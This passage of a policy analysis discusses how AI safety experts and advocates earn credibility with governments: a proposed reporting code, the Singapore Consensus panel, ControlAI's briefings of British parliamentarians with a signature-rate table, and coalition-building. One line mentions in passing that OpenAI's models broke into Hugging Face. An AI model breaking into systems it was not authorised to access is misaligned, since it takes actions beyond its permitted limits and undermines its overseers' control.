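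There is no evidence yet that the code would make research more reliable or officials more trusting, and Navaie says it is not "a validated intervention". So far it has been tried on only eight well-known papers, all of which scored zero for full reporting of results, funding and conflicts. The write-up is also inconsistent. It says that independent verification scored near zero in every group of papers, but its table gives three of the four groups between 0.75 and 1 out of 2.

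Following the code would take time, and a company that adopted it alone would fall behind its rivals. Navaie therefore wants conferences, funders and regulators to require it, and suggests that funders spend 5–10% of their safety research budgets on attempts to refute important claims. Even 5% of the $1.85 billion that Manifund's list of donors expected to give in 2026 would be over $90 million, though much of that money doesn't go to research. Coefficient Giving could start such a programme on its own.

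### Panels convened by governments

A panel can help reduce the suspicion that many experts are repeating one donor's view. When a government convenes the panel, a minister can cite its report without vouching for any one expert. Singapore's government convened the experts behind the Singapore Consensus. The contributors include staff of OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Alibaba and Huawei, and officials from several governments' AI institutes, so a critic can't easily attribute the result to one country or company. But familiar donors and advocates were also involved. Jaan Tallinn and Hendrycks contributed, and the Future of Life Institute helped run the project.

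Panels reach agreement by leaving things out. Yoshua Bengio and colleagues describe the Singapore Consensus as a scientific consensus on research priorities, "not a policy document". When Bengio announced an update to the International AI Safety Report in October 2025, Connor Leahy, an advocate of strict limits on AI, complained that it left out superintelligence and loss of control. The Singapore Consensus does cover loss of control, so panels don't have to avoid the subject.

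These reports are also slow to produce. The experts met in Singapore in May 2026, two months before OpenAI's models broke into Hugging Face. No study seems to have measured whether either report made policymakers trust the field more.

### Respectability or bluntness

Some experts think the field should protect its reputation by giving narrow technical advice. Anton Leicht, who writes about AI policy, argues that the field's best assets are its experts' credibility and the public's vague support for regulation, and that a badly run popular movement could ruin both. His view appears in *The AI safety movement needs normies*, published by Transformer, whose main funder is Coefficient Giving. The policy analyst Dean Ball said after the AI summit in Delhi that many people in global policy circles find talk of human-level AI impolite and slightly discrediting. CeSIA's head, who favours bluntness,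 concedes that international institutions keep pure advocacy groups at a distance.

The best evidence for modest proposals is probably SB 53, which required much less than SB 1047 and became law. But if lawmakers don't believe the warnings behind such a law, it may have no defenders when it becomes inconvenient.

ControlAI, a campaign group that wants to stop the development of superintelligence, tells legislators directly that AI could cause human extinction. Its staff ask British parliamentarians to sign a statement that mentions extinction and calls for binding regulation. In *What We Learned from Briefing 140+ Lawmakers on the Threat from AI*, García Martínez recalls that the parliamentarians and aides who first saw the statement all predicted that nobody would sign it. More than 100 had signed by February 2026. She also reports that a legislator's party made less difference to a meeting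 than she had expected.

By May the total was 125, from all the main British legislatures. About half of the politicians who were not already supporters signed after a briefing. lgonza's *How effective is ControlAI's parliamentary outreach?* compares the campaign with eight others and ranks it among the fastest in recent British history. Its writers disclose that they belong to a group that works with ControlAI, and they invited ControlAI to comment on their draft.

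Their ranking depends on who is counted. About 47 of the 125 were members of the House of Commons (MPs), and the rest sat in the House of Lords or in the Scottish, Welsh and Northern Irish legislatures.

| Campaign | Aim | Signatories | Per year | MPs per year |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ControlAI | Regulation of powerful AI | 125 in 16 months | 94 | 35 |
| Zero Hour | Climate and nature law | 246 in 5.5 years | 45 | 35 |
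| People's Pledge | Referendum on the EU | 87 in 12 months | 87 | 87 |
| The Big Ask | Climate law | 412 in 3.5 years | 118 | 118 |

Counting only MPs, ControlAI was no faster than Zero Hour and much slower than the other two. Its achievement is still notable because it started with no contacts in Parliament and few members knew its subject. It also had only about three people briefing British politicians, while The Big Ask had more than 100 staff.

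A signature is also weaker evidence of belief than it looks. The statement reports that Nobel Prize winners and company heads have said extinction from AI should be a priority, which is true whether or not they are right. It then asks the government to keep an existing promise. Later signatories may have been following colleagues, since García Martínez says support spread more easily after the first 40 or 50.

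Some supporters have done more than sign. Eleven MPs backed an amendment that would let ministers shut down data centres in an AI emergency, though the Commons had not considered it by May. Luciana Berger, a former Labour MP who now sits in the Lords, was leading the campaign by July, according to Ahmed's *Should AI be formally recognized as a national and global security threat?* (2026). However, lgonza counts only about one ministerial meeting for ControlAI between late 2024 and the end of 2025, compared with at least 530 for the AI industry.

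ControlAI's results show that bluntness doesn't put off every legislator, but they don't show that it works better than tact. ControlAI could test this by randomly assigning politicians to a blunt or a narrow briefing, then asking them all how much they trust the speaker. With 140 briefings, it could measure a difference in sign-ups to within about 17 percentage points. It is also running a harder test in the United States, where by spring 2026 its staff had briefed 18 members of Congress and aides in more than 90 offices.

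### A wider coalition

Another group of advocates thinks people in the field talk mostly to each other. In a survey from about 2024, 17 prominent AI safety experts named overly theoretical arguments and insularity as the field's biggest mistakes. Richard Ngo said in the survey that outsiders struggle to know how far to trust the field's stated motives, because people with those motives tend to act the same way as people deliberately pursuing power.

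Transformer describes organisers who want to work with people worried about jobs, children and data centres. Public opinion favours them, but there is little evidence that this support will extend to concern about extinction, which came last among the public's AI concerns in a 2025 poll. A protest against the AI race in San Francisco in March 2026 drew at most a couple of hundred people. Leicht fears that a movement that takes up every complaint about AI would drop the danger that experts care about most.

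Wider movements are also harder to control. The Center for AI Safety hired John Sherman, a former television producer, to reach ordinary people, and parted with him about two weeks later, after clips had surfaced in which he said the proper reaction to the AI race was to burn down the companies' labs. He said he regretted the wording and had meant that the public would want to shut AI down. In April 2026 someone threw a petrol bomb at Sam Altman's house. The man police arrested had reportedly posted 34 messages on a public forum run by the protest group PauseAI, which condemned the attack. Under the faultlessness test, better vetting would have avoided the damage from Sherman's remarks, but no group can vet everyone who posts on its forum.

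### What each measure costs

Experts who avoid ties to AI companies look more independent, but they know less about unreleased models. Doubts about an expert's knowledge can damage credibility with policymakers as much as doubts about honesty, so these experts may end up no more credible. Evaluators such as METR try to avoid this choice by refusing the companies' money while still accepting access to their models. Navaie wants them to disclose that access too, so that readers know which results an outsider couldn't reproduce.

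Caution can do harm if the danger is close, because an official who hears a wide range and "low confidence" may wait for a better estimate. Some forecasters now expect AI to replace the best human researchers in 2027. Experts can reduce the risk of delay by saying what the government should do despite the uncertainty. García Martínez began making recommendations earlier in her briefings after a parliamentarian complained that he could go home "very aware" and still not know what to do.

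New messengers have their own interests. A trade union that warns about AI has members' jobs to protect and would probably oppose automation even if there were no risk of extinction, so its support for a bill is weak evidence of that risk. The union can still win votes for the bill that experts can't.

Some advocates propose a division of labour, in which quiet advisers keep their access while campaigners speak bluntly. CeSIA's head points out that other policy fields work this way. But almost all the think tanks whose staff discuss extinction freely with CeSIA's head are vague about it in public. An adviser can reasonably choose to discuss cyberattacks rather than extinction in a half-hour meeting. But if the adviser's organisation hides what it believes, a leaked email revealing those beliefs could harm it more than using the word "extinction" would have.
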